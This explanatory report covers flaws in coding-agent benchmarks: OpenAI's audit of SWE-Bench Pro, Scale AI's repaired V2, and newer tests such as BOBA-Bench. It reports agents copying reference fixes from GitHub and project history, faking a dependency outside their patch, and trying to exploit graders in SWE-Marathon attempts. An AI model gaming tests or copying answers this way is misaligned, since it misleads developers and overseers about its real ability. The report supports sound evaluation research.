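The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure makes the rise look larger than it was, because GPT-5 scored it at medium effort with the $2 limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6%, also in the autumn of 2025, and the rise from that score is 37 points instead of 57.

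Tests by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, show how much the scaffold affected scores. In the spring of 2026, the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared a plain command-line scaffold with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with the plain scaffold and 54.7% with Codex, both below the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher with Codex than with the plain scaffold.

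Some agents also copied the real fix. The test environment, like that of the original SWE-bench, contained later changes to the project, and agents with internet access could find the fix on GitHub. CAIS hid the project history and blocked GitHub in its own runs, but warned that more capable models might find other ways to cheat. Dan and colleagues later found that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 points on the public set.

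In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because of this copying, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. It switched to DeepSWE, a benchmark from the data company Datacurve, which had a commercial interest in replacing a competitor's test with its own. The change raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 at 73. That Codex agent had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. DeepSWE also has faults, including incomplete task descriptions that *TestJack* found.

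### OpenAI's audit

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI retracted its recommendation, a date that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* gives. OpenAI had audited the 731 public tasks as follows:

1. An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell whether an unstated detail followed from the project's conventions.
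3. An OpenAI researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken.
4. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and real fix before seeing the automated analysis. The human review judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken.

OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither could find faults in the other 445. The engineers agreed with the agents' choice of fault category in 74% of cases and found several faults in one task more often than the agents did.

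OpenAI grouped the faults into four types. Two were the narrow and wide tests it had already found in Verified, which it now called overly strict tests and underspecified prompts.

Dan and colleagues describe a missing requirement in a task from vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. According to the task description, the program should use the name of an application's folder if it can't read the application's name. For a folder called `Sample.app`, agents returned "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample".

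A misleading prompt contradicts the tests. In one Open Library task, the description specified a single space where the test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass. A task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, required a cache to store data for quick reuse. The tests checked only what happened after errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

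In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu also applied their automatic check for overspecified tests to SWE-Bench Pro. It flagged 258 tasks, or 35%, compared with 23% of Verified. This is the third estimate of roughly that size, but they had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure how often the check flagged a sound task by mistake.

### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

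If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, yet the best score was 80.3%. This is partly because low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

A score of 80.3% means that the system passed 587 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task and every task with low-coverage tests, that leaves some successes to explain:

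```text
sound tasks                       731 − 249 = 482
with low-coverage tests added     482 + 69  = 551
successes still to explain        587 − 551 = 36
```

The system must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, as leading systems did on Verified. The minimum is 26 if the agents' lower counts are used, which were 200 broken tasks and 4.1% with low-coverage tests.

### Scale AI's repaired version

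Scale AI's most detailed response was SWE-Bench Pro V2, which it released with the company Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which left 642. This is 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, largely because it includes 247 tasks whose main problem was in the grading software or test environment. The number with faulty descriptions or tests is much closer to OpenAI's:

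| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 148 | 64 |

These 212 tasks make up 29% of the original 731. The remaining 21 of the 480 had various other edits.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing faults that automated audits had flagged. They corrected descriptions but did not loosen tests, because looser tests would have changed what the benchmark measured. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the real fix, then wrote a solution from each repaired description. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved the vuls task that every earlier set-up had failed.

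The new rules also make cheating harder. An agent can connect only to its own language model, and the grading program applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project. Using a fresh copy caught agents that had been unable to download a piece of software and had made a fake version of it outside their patch. Their work passed in the original environment but failed in the fresh copy.

With the faults repaired, the full set was nearly saturated. Dan and colleagues therefore also released a Hard set of 51 tasks. These are results from October 2026:

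| System | V2 (642 tasks) | Hard (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The Hard set separates strong systems from weaker ones but can't rank the leaders, because it has only 51 tasks and a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The way tasks were selected contributed to the low scores, since a task qualified only if at least two of five model families had failed it.

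The results suggest that much of the improvement since 2025 was real, because the best systems solved nearly every task without access to the published fixes. But those fixes are older than the models, and the new rules can't prevent a model from reproducing a fix from its training data.

Developers kept using SWE-Bench Pro after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In August, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reported a score from a version its authors had altered so that agents couldn't read the answer in the project's history. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) still listed SWE-Bench Pro scores in November. The original, altered and repaired versions are all in use, so readers can no longer tell from the benchmark's name alone which version a model was tested on.

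### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

Better tests still leave out much of what maintainers care about. METR had found that maintainers would not merge about half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that passed the tests. On 8 June 2026 Cognition, the maker of Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to cover more of what maintainers look for. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models have already shown they can write correct code, but that it is still unclear whether they can write good code.

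Each task consists of a repository and one real issue. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric, which is a list of criteria written by a maintainer. The rubric covers whether the change behaves correctly, leaves existing features working, builds cleanly and follows the project's style and conventions. In the bill-splitting example, a patch that charged the leftover cent correctly could still lose marks for not using the project's existing function for rounding money.

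Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post from 24 June, reported that the best initial score on the hardest subset was 13.4%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison. The difference between the two scores does not measure progress, because they come from different versions of the benchmark.

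Hyrax concludes that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of Opus 4.8's changes. This is slightly overstated, because a written rubric can only approximate a maintainer's decision. But asking maintainers directly also has problems. METR's reviewers often rejected human fixes that their projects had already merged, whereas a rubric at least applies the same criteria to every patch.

Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

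### Requests as users write them

SWE-Bench Pro made task descriptions longer and more precise, but real requests to coding agents tend to be short and vague. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, August 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real sessions with the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, users described only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with minor details such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. Users rarely explained how to reproduce a bug or what should happen instead.

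The researchers took 381 tasks from the two benchmarks and used GPT-5.4 to sort the information in each description by type and rewrite it in a casual style. They could then remove one type at a time while keeping the same code and tests. For the main comparison, they matched the mix of information in real requests.

Average scores for seven models fell by 6.4 points. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Scores fell more on bug fixes than on new features, by averages of about 9 and 4 points. Stating the desired behaviour raised scores on bug fixes by 8 points, and explaining why a feature was wanted raised scores by up to 7. Instructions for reproducing a bug made no measurable difference, perhaps because the agents could work these out by running the code. The casual style also had little effect.

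The 6.4-point fall may overstate how many more useless patches the agents produced, because the hidden tests still required details that the shorter requests no longer mentioned. An agent could satisfy a reasonable reading of the request and still fail, which SWE-Bench Pro's added requirements were meant to prevent. A real user could also answer a question or correct the agent after its first attempt, but the benchmark uses only the opening request. The seven models did not include the strongest ones of the time, which may be better or worse at guessing what a user wants.

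### Longer jobs and chains of requests

Most repository benchmarks give an agent one task in code that people wrote, and then reset everything. In June, *SWE-Marathon* (2026) instead set 20 very long tasks. Attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens, and leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the grading program. In July, *ChainSWE* (2026) introduced chains of three to five bugs in the same codebase. It includes only chains in which a model could fix more than half of the bugs separately, so that a failure would more likely come from trouble carrying work forward than from one very hard bug.

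BOBA-Bench, which Amazon researchers released in November 2026, tests agents on chains of 20 requests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes 280 chains built from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent gets each request in a new conversation but works on the code left by its earlier attempts. Hidden tests check the code after every request. The agent never sees the results, and the chain continues even if the code fails.

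Ten models completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of whole chains. These rates are not directly comparable. If errors were independent, a 95% success rate per request would complete about 36% of chains.

The 51% is higher because a chain counts as complete if all the hidden tests pass at the end, even if the agent made a mistake earlier and repaired it by accident or while doing other work. Only 39% of chains had no failed requests or broken tests along the way, which is close to 36%.

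The table gives results for five of the ten models:

| Model | Requests completed within chains | Chains completed | Chains without any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

The first column shows that errors were not independent, because agents succeeded on far fewer requests within a chain than one at a time. To find out why, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same later requests on different versions of the code. When the earlier work had passed its tests, it made little difference whether a person or the agent had written it, with an average gap of about one point. Undetected mistakes mattered much more. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when no earlier requests were failing and on 61.1%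 when three or more were.

Some of that fall happened because hard requests tend to cluster. But on the same requests, agents still failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from code with an undetected mistake than when they started from the human developers' code at the same point.

Checks by other models helped little. When the ten models judged finished work as correct or incorrect, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Telling a model once that verification had failed and giving it one chance to repair the code raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The repairs also broke working tests, raising the share of chains in which this happened by 3 to 9 percentage points.

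Language models wrote and checked the benchmark's task descriptions, and no person has reviewed them. While building it, Cuadron and Gupta had two models attempt the tasks starting from the developers' code, and together the models solved only 78%. The researchers rewrote some of the unsolved tasks and kept others that they judged hard but fair. Any faulty requests that remain would do more damage here than in a benchmark of single tasks, because one impossible request makes a whole chain impossible to complete. Cuadron and Gupta also note that many of the projects are small, and that 20 requests in a row do not always depend on each other.

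### The proposal for an audit trail

On 15 November 2026 Ganhotra proposed that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine, has accepted the article. His complaint is that companies choose coding tools by scores whose known faults they never see. Under his proposal, each score would come with

- the results of any manual review, including which tasks the reviewers removed;
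- the function names and other details that the tests require without saying so;
- the measures taken against leaked answers, and the uncertainty that remains;
- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

He wants the same rules for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI did not explain how it had built or checked the test, or give results for other companies' models, and outsiders could not run the test.

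SWE-Bench Pro V2 already includes much of what Ganhotra asks for, including a count of each type of fault and scores on a separate Hard set. This is harder for private benchmarks, because publishing their tasks for outsiders to check could also put the answers in the next model's training data. A developer could let an independent auditor inspect the tasks privately and publish only the number and types of faults.

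This excuse doesn't apply to public benchmarks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its finding that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken, but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other developers could not recalculate their scores using only the tasks OpenAI considered sound.
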